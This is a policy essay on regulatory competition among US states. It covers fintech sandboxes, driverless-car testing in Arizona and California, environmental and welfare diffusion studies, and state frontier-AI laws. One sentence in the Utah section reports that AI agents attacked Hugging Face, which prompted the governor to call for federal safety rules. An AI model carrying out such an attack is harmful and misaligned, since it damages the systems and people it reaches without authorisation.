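Arizona's fintech sandbox did not require a local office. A firm could serve up to 10,000 residents for two years without a state licence, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2021). By June 2021 only ten companies had taken part, and none were enrolled in any of the four states then accepting applications: Arizona, Florida, Utah and Wyoming. Allen later counted 14 past and present participants in Arizona, or about two a year.

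Most other states did worse. Wyoming had no participants almost two years after it began taking applications, and West Virginia had one, according to RealClearPolicy's *State Lawmakers Need to Make Regulatory Sandboxes a Success* (2022). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2022), a free-market think tank, reported that at least 11 states had created sandboxes of some kind by August 2022, but only Arizona, Hawaii and West Virginia had admitted a fintech firm. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau attracted only one participant to its first scheme between 2016 and 2019, according to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office (2023).

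The most convincing explanation is that most states had little to waive. Hawaii was an exception. Its licensing rules had made it too expensive for cryptocurrency trading platforms to operate there, and 11 companies joined its sandbox. One of them, the bitcoin app River Financial, told Pew that it probably couldn't have served Hawaii otherwise. River did not join the sandboxes in Arizona, Florida, Utah and Wyoming, where it could already operate legally. A Louisiana lawmaker who proposed a sandbox in 2021 could suggest only cryptocurrency firms as users. A fellow Republican pointed out that people in the state could already buy cryptocurrency, and the bill failed in committee.

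A waiver from one state is also of limited use to a firm that wants to sell in all fifty and must still obey federal law. Andrew Lorentz, a financial technology lawyer, told Pew that sandboxes would have to link several states and reach "some firmer understanding with the feds". Seven of the 11 states did allow reciprocity, which lets a firm in one state's sandbox operate in another's under temporary waivers, according to RealClearPolicy's *States Can Attract More Entrepreneurs by Sharing Sandboxes* (2022). The Wyoming Division of Banking invites firms from other sandboxes to consider Wyoming, but a firm must still apply to each state separately. Some start-ups found it easier to sell their software to a bank that already had a licence.

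RealClearPolicy's earlier article blamed strict entry rules for the empty sandboxes. Those rules may explain some of them, but the FCA was selective too and had plenty of participants. Publicity may also deter firms, since customers and rivals could infer that a firm that joins thinks its product might otherwise break the law. There is little evidence for this. Arizona announced its participants' names, but neither the state nor the companies published anything about the tests, and British firms found it easier to raise money after the FCA named them.

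States may have had other reasons to create sandboxes. Lee Reiners of Duke University called them "signaling mechanisms" that let lawmakers look forward-thinking. A sandbox can do that even with no participants, so low take-up won't necessarily discourage other states from creating one.

The Arizona scheme was part of the reason one company, the banking software maker BrightFi, moved to Phoenix in 2019. Its chief technology officer said the main benefit was meeting banks, regulators and non-profits. Grain Technology, by contrast, was based in New York when it joined the scheme to test a savings and credit product on Arizonans, as Consumer Finance Monitor (2018) reported.

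### Engineers, investors and electricity

When Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, his office said that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and that more than half of the world's venture capital for AI start-ups in 2024 had gone to the San Francisco Bay Area. His office had reason to choose flattering figures, but the concentration is hard to dispute. Jobs are more spread out. Stanford's AI Index, which his office cited, put California's share of American AI job postings in 2024 at 15.7%, ahead of Texas at 8.8% and New York at 5.8%.

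A start-up that leaves the Bay Area for lighter rules moves away from many of its potential hires and investors. These figures cannot rule out that California would have even more AI companies if its rules were lighter. But they do show that any pull from other states' rules has so far been weaker than the pull of being near other AI companies.

Developers have been much more willing to put data centres elsewhere. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, but the first site in its Stargate project is in Abilene, Texas. The site has a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A state that wants such a project needs land and a lot of electricity, and it will probably have to offer tax breaks, as in the contest for Google's data centre in India.

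### Pilots are cheap to move

These obstacles matter much less for a pilot. A company can run its software in another state without moving its engineers, so even a slightly faster approval might decide where it tests first. Bartik's figures are of little use here because they cover firms that were choosing where to locate or expand. Rules could therefore strongly affect where companies run pilots, even if they have almost no effect on where companies put their headquarters.

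The fintech record suggests that lighter rules attract companies only when an existing rule is a real obstacle to them. Pilots cost as little to move to Wyoming as to Hawaii, but the companies went to Hawaii. Medical AI products face such obstacles more often, which fits the fact that all of Utah's known participants work in health care.

A pilot is also the least valuable of the four prizes, so a state has little reason to undercut a neighbour for one. It might still relax its rules if its politicians wanted publicity or hoped the company would later open an office, as BrightFi did.

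Driverless-car tests are more valuable to a state because they bring in vehicles and staff. Uber moved its test cars to Arizona in December 2016 after California revoked their registrations.

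## Driverless-car testing in Arizona and California

Uber was choosing between Arizona, which required almost nothing before a test, and California, which required an application, trained drivers and regular reports. Companies have tested driverless cars under both approaches for about a decade, a longer record than any AI sandbox has. That record includes a death, several suspensions and a working taxi service.

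### Two sets of rules

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, signed an executive order in August 2015 that told state agencies to support driverless testing. According to the Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, a licensed employee or contractor had to monitor each car, and a new Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee would advise the transport department. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) listed "no special permits or licensing required" among the state's attractions.

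Arizona had no rule against driverless cars that it needed to waive, and it chose not to write one. Unlike a regulatory sandbox, its offer to companies had no list of participants, no end date and no requirement to report results.

The fullest comparison of the two states is in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report on the Tempe death by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. California adopted its first testing rules in September 2014. A company needed a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). To get one for a car with a person inside, it had to train its drivers, have them watch the system or control the car at all times, and test under controlled conditions first. It could not charge passengers. It had to report crashes and,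 once a year, disengagements (occasions when the driver or the software ended automated driving).

Disengagement counts can mislead. A company can lower its count by letting its software drive longer in difficult situations before handing control to a human, which is more dangerous. A cautious company that hands over control early will have a higher count and look less safe. The NTSB cited this criticism and warned that California's rules were not necessarily the best available.

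### Uber's quarrel with California

In mid-December 2016 Uber began a self-driving service in San Francisco without a permit, although 20 other companies had one. Uber argued that its cars did not need a permit because they could not drive themselves continuously. VOA's *Uber Moves Self-Driving Cars From California to Arizona* (2016) notes that Uber still advertised them as self-driving. The permit cost only $150, so the fee was probably not the problem, but having one would have required Uber to report its crashes and disengagements.

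After a week of talks, the DMV said it would revoke the registrations of all 16 cars and invited Uber to apply for a permit. Uber declined, and the next day it sent the cars to Arizona.

Ducey was promoting Arizona on social media as the talks failed. "California may not want you, but we do," he said, and he called it a matter of "economic development". WGBH (2018) quoted him as saying, "Arizona welcomes Uber self-driving cars with open arms and wide open roads."

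Karnataka's lawmakers mentioned competition from other states in general terms, while Ducey named California, Uber and the rules he thought would drive the company away. But he did not relax any rules to win Uber. He was advertising an order he had issued 16 months earlier, before the dispute began.

Uber also came back to California, accepting a state permit in March 2017 for two Volvos and 48 approved backup drivers, according to the Associated Press' *Uber self-driving cars to return to California streets* (2017). It had left over the permit rule less than three months earlier. Uber kept most of its new activity elsewhere, and by March 2018 it had 40 test cars, 254 vehicle operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe, a city next to Phoenix.

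### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On 1 March 2018 Ducey signed a second order, which set terms for testing cars with nobody inside. A company had to send the state a written statement that its cars met a few basic requirements, such as being able to stop safely if the system failed. The transport department had no process for checking whether the statement was true. Uber did not have to file one, because its cars still carried an operator.

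On the evening of 18 March, one of those cars killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data and found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a cyclist, but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash and not prevent it, and had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Emergency braking therefore depended on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked back at the road about one second before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

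Uber stopped testing in every city the next day. On 26 March Ducey suspended Uber's testing in Arizona. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2018), he called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to meet his expectation that public safety would come first. The suspension had little immediate effect on Uber, which had already stopped testing, and none on other companies. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May.

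### What the safety board found

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. The contributing factors it named were Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight" of testing.

Uber's testing division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phones, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in this crash.

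Before the fatal crash, Uber's test cars had been involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while in automated mode, most of them minor rear-end collisions, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Investigators learned that Arizona's oversight committee and two state departments had collected no information from companies to monitor their safety. Arizona therefore had no routine way to find out that Uber had halved its crews.

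California's permit rules might not have prevented the death. Uber gave its operators three weeks of training, including closed-course driving, and forbade them to use phones, so it would have met many of the rules on paper. California also did not require a second operator. The NTSB knew of no comprehensive study of whether any state's rules made testing safer.

A good reviewer might still have spotted the weaknesses. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed cameras that sound a chime when a driver looks away for several seconds. None of these changes required a scientific advance. Uber also revised its software, and in its own simulation the new version braked more than four seconds before the point of impact.

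The NTSB recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review it before granting a permit. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, to make companies' voluntary safety assessments mandatory and to evaluate the submissions.

Arizona punished Uber after the death but kept its testing rules. The state set up a research institute for automated vehicles in October 2018, but in November 2019 the NTSB complained that other companies could still test in the state exactly as Uber had. In 2021 the legislature put much of Ducey's 2018 order into law, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

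In July 2018, Pennsylvania, where Uber's testing division had its headquarters, published guidance that asked for a second operator, or extra training for a single one, in tests above 25 miles per hour. State officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced them. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state did so, and the officials thought companies valued the permit as a stamp of approval. Uber, one of the six, resumed testing under a Pennsylvania permit in December 2018 and later limited itself to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

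### Waymo in Phoenix

The best evidence for Arizona's approach is Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo began running cars with nobody in the driver's seat in a Phoenix suburb in late 2017. Smart Cities Dive reported in March 2018 that Arizona had just given it a permit to operate a ride service. In October 2020, Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix. California did not let it charge for driverless rides across San Francisco until August 2023.

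The rules probably explain some of that gap. By November 2019 Waymo held California's only permit for testing without a driver but had not yet used it. The weather was good in both states, so it explains little of the difference. The streets may explain more, since those in suburban Phoenix are wide and orderly compared with San Francisco's.

California continued to attract testers, however. Twenty companies had permits when Uber left in December 2016, and by January 2019 the DMV had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator. Permits don't measure how much companies drive, but few companies would have applied if the rules had been as unworkable as Ducey suggested. Waymo kept its headquarters in California and built large services in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles.

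The latest safety figures come from Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. On those figures, people in Phoenix had access to a safer kind of taxi years before most Californians. But the analysis covers one company across several states, so it does not show whether Arizona's or California's rules produced safer testing, or how a careless company would have behaved under either.

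### California suspends Cruise and restricts Waymo

People have also been badly hurt under California's stricter rules. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented their safety, including by not initially showing officials footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed the claim about the footage.

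Cruise then paused driverless operations in every state. The California DMV thus helped stop Cruise cars in Phoenix, even though Arizona had taken no such step. Cruise never recovered its position, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

In a similar case, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and that another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The restriction covers both Waymo's commercial permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (MyNewsLA, 2026).

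Waymo responded by suspending freeway driving in all five areas where it offered the service, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company emphasised that the incidents on Highway 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. That is reassuring, but it also means that a count of injury crashes would not include them.

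In both cases, a strict state's decision also affected drivers and pedestrians in states with lighter rules. A company that runs much the same software everywhere has good reason to treat a fault in San Francisco as a possible fault in Phoenix, and it may also fear for its reputation. This effect is missing from the race argument, which rests on the assumption that a company can escape a strict state's judgement by operating elsewhere.

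### Texas and Ontario

Texas's rules were at first even looser than Arizona's. A 2017 law stopped state agencies and cities from regulating the operation of driverless cars. In 2025 lawmakers removed the ban on state regulation and required companies to get authorisation before carrying goods or passengers commercially without a human driver. Enforcement began on 28 May 2026.

The new requirement is mild. According to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, a company states in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law, stop safely after a failure and meet a few other conditions. It pays no fee, and the authorisation never expires. The department must approve any complete application, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill, so officials cannot reject a company because they doubt its safety plan. A test like Uber's in Tempe would need no authorisation,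 because the car had an operator and no paying passengers.

Texas can now stop a dangerous service, which its agencies previously had little power to do, but the process is slow. The department must first give the company notice and time to correct the problem. If the company appeals and no hearing takes place within 60 days, the authorisation automatically takes effect again. California's freeway restriction, by contrast, took effect on the day the DMV imposed it.

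Texas's reason for tightening its rules is unclear. The sponsor's statement of intent in the bill analysis is about safety equipment on trucks and does not mention driverless cars. Texas may have acted because it already had many driverless cars on its roads, which reduced its need to attract others and gave it greater reason to worry about accidents.

Ontario took the opposite route. The Government of Ontario's *Pilot Project — Automated Vehicles* (2015) banned automated vehicles from its roads except in an approved test. The pilot, which began in 2016, works much like a sandbox. Companies need approval, at least 5 million Canadian dollars of insurance and, at first, a driver in the seat. They must report collisions within ten days. Officials meet them twice a year to discuss progress, according to the Government of Ontario's *Automated Vehicle Pilot Program*. The original regulation required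 the transport minister to evaluate the pilot within ten years.

Ontario allowed driverless tests from January 2019. At that point its pilot had nine participants, including Uber, with only ten vehicles between them, according to Global News' *Transportation minister announces driverless cars allowed on Ontario roads*. Uber alone had run four times as many cars in Tempe.

Ontario's caution did not keep Waymo away permanently. The province admitted Waymo to its pilot in October 2026, and the company planned to begin with drivers at the wheel and carry passengers in Toronto in 2028, according to *Waymo to launch robotaxis in Toronto under pilot program for self-driving vehicles* (Reynolds, 2026). The pilot's regulation is due to end in October 2027, according to *Ontario Clears Waymo for Toronto Robotaxi Testing Ahead of 2028 Goal* (EconoTimes, 2026), so Waymo may need an extension to carry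 passengers in 2028. Toronto would get its service about eight years after Phoenix, though snow and heavy traffic may have delayed Waymo as much as the rules did.

### How well the case fits the race argument

Uber's cars left San Francisco the day after the company stopped testing there, which shows that a test fleet can move in response to a rule. Uber's headquarters stayed in the city. Uber was an exception even among companies with test fleets, since 20 others already had the permit it refused.

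A state that drops its permit requirement may attract mainly the companies that would not apply for a permit. Waymo obtained permits in California and Ontario, so a review of safety plans would probably not have kept the company out of Arizona, although it might have delayed its arrival. With such a review, Arizona could perhaps have had both Waymo's taxis and a second person in Uber's cars.

The evidence that states loosen their rules in response to each other is weaker. Ducey clearly wanted to benefit from California's strictness, but California kept its permits. It began allowing tests without a driver in April 2018, a month after Ducey's second order. However, state law already required the DMV to write rules for both testing and public use, and the new permits had stricter conditions than the old ones. Pennsylvania and Texas later added requirements.

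Almost all of the harm from the Tempe crash stayed within Arizona. Herzberg died on an Arizona road, and the state's voters heard about it at once. Before the crash, though, Arizona had gathered no safety information from the companies. As in the two-state example, such inattention can encourage states to undercut each other's rules even when the harm doesn't cross state lines.

It is unclear whether Arizona's rules were weaker than its residents wanted. Ducey won re-election by about 14 percentage points eight months after the crash, but few people choose a governor based on driverless-car policy. The legislature's decision in 2021 to keep his approach is better evidence of political support, although legislators may also have wanted to keep the companies in the state.

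Herzberg's death is weak evidence about which state had the safer rules. If testing had been equally dangerous in both states and companies had driven equally far in each, a single death would have been as likely in Arizona as in California. Arizona did not require companies to report their mileage, so there is no good way to compare the two states' crash rates for those years. Chance also played a large part, since Arizona's record might have looked excellent under the same rules if the car's operator had looked up a few seconds earlier. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact.

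Uber's relocation is also hard to generalise from. The company left California after publicly defying a regulator, perhaps partly to avoid backing down. Its return within three months suggests that it found the permit tolerable.

### Why software is harder to judge

When a car hits someone, the victim, place and time are usually clear. Tempe police arrived four minutes after the dispatcher notified them, the car had recorded the crash from several angles, and a federal agency spent 20 months investigating the cause. Harm from other AI systems can be harder to detect. A patient who becomes ill after software renews the wrong prescription may blame an existing illness, and a tenant who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. Either may also live in a different state from the one that approved the test.

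A company that wants to carry passengers in San Francisco must eventually test on the city's streets, whatever it has learned in Tempe, which gives California some power over it. But a chatbot company can learn much of what it needs from users in any state. If it chooses a state that doesn't require reports, as Arizona didn't, officials may learn of a mistake only when a customer notices it and complains.

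## Whether states copy laxer or stricter rules

Governor Ducey used California's strictness to advertise Arizona, but California kept requiring permits. For a race to the bottom, states must change their own rules because of what their rivals do, which is the third premise of the race argument. It isn't enough for one state to profit from another's rules.

### Why laws spread

Suppose Nevada follows Utah in letting software renew prescriptions. This would be competition if Nevada feared that AI health companies would otherwise choose Utah. It would be learning if Nevada's officials had read Utah's results and found that the software made few mistakes, and imitation if they had copied Utah because it is known for AI policy, without checking the results. Or the same trade association may have taken the same bill to both legislatures. The law would look identical in every case, so researchers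 look for clues in which states copied which, and when.

| Reason | States most likely to copy | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Those that want the same firms | States follow a rival's cuts but not its increases |
| Learning | Those with a similar problem | States act after results appear, and avoid policies that failed elsewhere |
| Imitation | Smaller states with less expertise | States copy a prominent state quickly, before any results |
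| Shared lobbying | Those where the same groups have influence | The same wording appears in states that do not compete |

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied the antismoking policies of the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They found evidence of learning, imitation of larger cities, and economic competition between nearby cities. They also found coercion by state governments, which for AI rules would correspond to federal pressure on the states. Imitation faded sooner than the other effects. Larger cities learned more from others, imitated less and worried less about losing business to their neighbours.

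The reasons are harder to separate when lobbyists cite the threat of competition. A governor who says a bill will drive companies away may believe it or be repeating what the companies said.

### Tests on pollution rules

Pollution rules offer the longest record. In simplified form, researchers estimate this equation for each state and year:

state's strictness = a + b × (average strictness of its competitors) + other factors

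If b is positive, states move in the same direction as their competitors. That direction could be up or down, so researchers also check whether a state responds differently when it is stricter than its competitors than when it is laxer. In a race to the bottom, a state that inspects 100 plants a year while its rivals inspect 80 would cut back, and a state that inspects 60 would stay where it is.

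Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet (2002) measured the strictness of states' environmental rules by what manufacturers spent on controlling pollution, an imperfect measure because spending also depends on which industries a state has. States responded to their immediate neighbours within two years and to more distant states within five. They responded to competitors that had been stricter but not to laxer ones, the opposite of what happens in a race to the bottom. Arik Levinson (2003) found the same basic response and asked whether competition had intensified in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration gave states more control over environmental policy. He found no convincing evidence that it had.

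In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, Konisky (2007) studied how state agencies enforced federal laws on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000, rather than what companies spent. States clearly responded to their economic competitors, but they followed them towards stricter enforcement as well as laxer enforcement.

An average across all states could hide a race among the most vulnerable ones, so a companion paper, *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky, 2007), tested whether states responded more if their economies were small, slow-growing, reliant on mobile industries or heavily polluting. Only size seemed to matter, and the evidence for that was modest. In several tests, the only states that responded were those with the least reason to fear losing firms.

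The evidence has since moved towards the race argument. Neal Woods had already found in 2006 that states cut back their enforcement of mining rules when they enforced more strictly than their competitors, but did not increase it when they enforced less strictly. Konisky and Woods's *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* examined 35 years of mining and air pollution enforcement and found the same pattern in both. In mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. Konisky had earlier written the best-known study against this finding, which covered less than half as many years.

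An AI sandbox resembles enforcement more than legislation. An agency can inspect fewer mines without a vote, and few residents will notice. A waiver for one company is similarly easy to miss, so states could undercut each other through waivers without changing their published laws. Legislation can also spread through competition. Woods found that states adopting laws against setting stricter pollution standards than the federal ones responded to the policies of bordering states and to differences between their business costs and those of a wider group of economic peers.

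### Tests on welfare benefits

Researchers have asked the same question about welfare, where politicians feared that generous benefits would attract poor people from other states. *Asymmetric Policy Interaction among Subnational Governments* examined benefits from 1983 to 1994 and found that states responded more to a neighbour's cuts than to its increases. But Berry, Fording and Hanson (2003), in *Reassessing the "Race to the Bottom" in State Welfare Policy*, studied 1960 to 1990 and found that states made only small adjustments when neighbours cut benefits. A state's poverty rate also did not jump when its benefits rose above its neighbours', so the feared migration was hard to detect.

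Both results can be true, since a response can be lopsided and still small. In 2002, Craig Volden, who also worked on the smoking study, offered a third possibility, that states wanted to raise benefits but hesitated to go first, according to the summary in *Inequality and Competition in State Redistributive Systems*. Inflation then reduces the value of the benefits without a vote to cut them.

If AI policy works as Volden described, competition would mostly show up as bills that legislators shelve or governors veto, which a count of waivers and repeals would not include.

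In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) reviewed research on labour, the environment, company law, and banking and finance. They concluded that a race needs firms that move in response to rules and governments that set rules to influence those moves. Both conditions held only rarely. Local politics more often produced a variety of rules, much as in Tiebout's model, and when rules did converge, the usual reason was deliberate coordination or imitation. Their review came before Konisky and Woods's longer study, so "rarely" calls for some caution in environmental policy. The review still shows that similar laws in several states are weak evidence of a race.

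### The California effect

Large markets can also raise standards elsewhere. In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's rules on car exhaust. Congress let California set stricter standards than the rest of the country and later let other states adopt them. Carmakers needed California's buyers, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standards to California's level.

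For a state's strict rule to spread, it must apply to products sold there, since a carmaker could escape a rule that applied only to cars made there by moving its factory. The state's market must also be too valuable to leave, and making one product for everyone must be cheaper than making a separate version for that state. Other states may then find the strict standard easier to adopt, because companies that already meet it have less reason to oppose it and may want their rivals to face the same costs.

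A safety plan for a powerful AI model fits these conditions well. Once a developer has written one for California, it can publish the same document in New York at little extra cost. It also cannot easily train separate models for Californians and Texans. But a company can have its chatbot disclose that it is an AI in one state and not in another, and Doctronic can renew prescriptions in Utah while leaving them to doctors elsewhere. California's size therefore gives it more influence over how companies build models than over how they use them in medicine or law.

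### California, New York and Illinois

The three states with laws on the most powerful models (often called frontier models) passed them within ten months of each other.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| What it added | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
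| State duties that compliance with a federal standard could satisfy | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, safety framework and audits |

The dates for Illinois come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

California's law was milder than the state's first attempt, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That bill would have required outside audits and made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI had warned that it would cause engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that this made no sense because the bill covered companies doing business in California wherever they were based. Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead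 of by how people used them. That objection did not depend on OpenAI's warning, though the warning may have influenced him.

California's law gave New York a model to follow but also led it to weaken its own bill. New York's legislature had first passed a stricter bill than the law in force today. According to Cooley, a law firm, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to mirror California's law. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but New York kept a faster reporting deadline and higher fines than California's.

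When Hochul signed these amendments, SB 53 had been in force for less than three months, too short a time for New York to have learned much from California's results. Competition is also an unlikely explanation, because the law protects New Yorkers wherever the developer has its offices. Deliberate coordination is the best explanation, as Carruthers and Lamoreaux would expect.

Illinois went further by requiring an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own safety policies. The bill passed almost unanimously, and its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the president's threats against state AI laws. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," she said, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois also did the most to let developers follow federal rules instead of its own. According to Morrison Foerster, a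 state agency must first decide that a federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer can then choose to follow that standard, but failing to comply with it breaks Illinois law.

California risked more jobs by regulating developers than New York or Illinois did, but its engineers and investors made departures unlikely.

### Utah's governor asks for stricter rules

Utah tried to join them while running its sandbox. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed HB 286, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). The bill would have made frontier developers publish safety and child protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments. It would also have protected whistleblowers. Fiefia had already dropped a mandatory outside audit, according to the Standard-Examiner's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share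 safety plans*.

On 12 February the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to Utah's HB 286 and called the bill "unfixable", PYMNTS reported. By 6 March, HB 286 was in the file for bills that had not passed, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The letter is good evidence of federal pressure, though legislators may have had other objections. The White House objected that the bill went against the administration's AI agenda, which is different from fearing that developers would leave Utah.

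Six months later, Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, asked Congress for similar rules. In an open letter of 14 September, he called for mandatory reporting of safety incidents, protection for employees who raise concerns, and independent evaluations of the most advanced models. KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety* connects the request to AI agents' recent attack on Hugging Face, which Cox said should concern everyone. He said he did not want a moratorium. Gehrke (2026), in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*, describes Cox as the latest of several governors from both parties to ask for national rules.

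Cox had earlier told technology executives at a state AI summit that government should not tell them how to develop AI but had to protect children, Cabrera reported in *‘States must act’*. Independent evaluations of advanced models come closer to supervising development. The attack seems to have changed his view of the risk. If so, this is a case of learning, though from an accident rather than from another state's policy.

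A state that feared losing firms would have a reason to ask Congress to act, because a national rule would also bind its rivals. But Cox also had a simpler reason, since Utah has few frontier developers and Congress can regulate those in every state. His letter shows what the governor of a sandbox state was willing to support, but it did not change Utah law and does not show what the state was willing to enact.

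### Colorado's retreat

Colorado is the most important case of a state loosening its rules because it had the broadest AI law of any state. Its 2024 act covered "high-risk" systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. It required companies to manage the risk of discrimination, assess their systems' effects and report problems to the attorney general.

Governor Polis signed the act with reservations in May 2024 and asked lawmakers to improve it before it took effect. In August 2025 they moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In March 2026, a working group led by the governor's office proposed a replacement. According to Cooley, the draft dropped the requirements for risk-management programmes, impact assessments and incident reports, along with the separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Companies would still have to tell people when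 AI had materially influenced a decision against them, and in some cases offer a human review.

Colorado lawmakers passed a narrower law, SB 26-189, which replaced the original on 14 May and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. The state will still regulate important decisions, so that description is partly fair. But a company that no longer has to look for discrimination before it uses a system is less likely to find it, and a rejected applicant can rarely see how the system treated other applicants.

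Companies were still asking for more time in the autumn. The attorney general published draft rules on 6 October and said that enforcement would at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise was not binding, and asked for at least 12 months after the final rules and an estimate of their cost. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology and banking groups also complained about conflicts with existing laws. In *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Mills (2026) reported in October that enforcement was on hold because of xAI's lawsuit.

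Several explanations fit parts of this history. The industry's warnings about companies avoiding Colorado probably played some part, but Polis wanted changes before any rival had relaxed a comparable law. The October complaints were about cost, timing and legal conflicts, which would trouble a company even if it never considered leaving. Federal pressure may have affected the final version, because President Trump had criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by name in his December 2025 order. That order cannot explain the delay, which lawmakers had approved four months earlier.

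In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying its rules on high-risk AI, after Colorado had postponed similar rules. Europe and Colorado were not competing for the same offices, so the two decisions suggest that both governments had found such rules hard to put into practice. But industry lobbied hard in both places, and European leaders also worried about falling behind the United States.

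In 2026 Colorado also passed a chatbot safety law, HB 26-1263, and the attorney general's draft rules cover both laws. A state intent on pleasing AI companies probably would not have added new duties in the same year. Colorado seems to have given up a broad law that few other states were copying, while continuing to regulate in areas where more states were doing the same.

### Texas, Virginia and the right to compute

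Texas narrowed its AI bill before passing it. In December 2024 Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican legislator, introduced HB 1709, which resembled Colorado's law and would have required impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In March 2025 he replaced it with HB 149, which removed most duties on private companies and mainly banned AI designed for certain harmful purposes.

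Both Texas bills included a sandbox. In the first bill, it would have offered companies temporary relief from demanding new requirements, but Texas dropped most of those requirements before adopting the sandbox. That permanently reduced the planned duties for every company, which was worth more to most of them than a temporary waiver.

Capriglione's change followed heavy criticism from industry and free-market groups and came soon after Trump returned to office and reversed federal AI policy. Legislators may have been thinking about competition, since Texas often advertises its light regulation. But HB 1709, like its successor, covered AI that affected Texans, so a developer could not have avoided it by locating in Oklahoma. Lobbying and the change in Washington are at least as good an explanation.

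Virginia's governor stated the competitive concern most clearly. The state's legislature passed HB 2094, another bill on high-risk AI, in February 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March, saying it would harm job creation, discourage new business investment and burden small firms. If competition motivated the veto, it stopped a new rule but did not repeal an old one, as Volden's account of welfare would predict.

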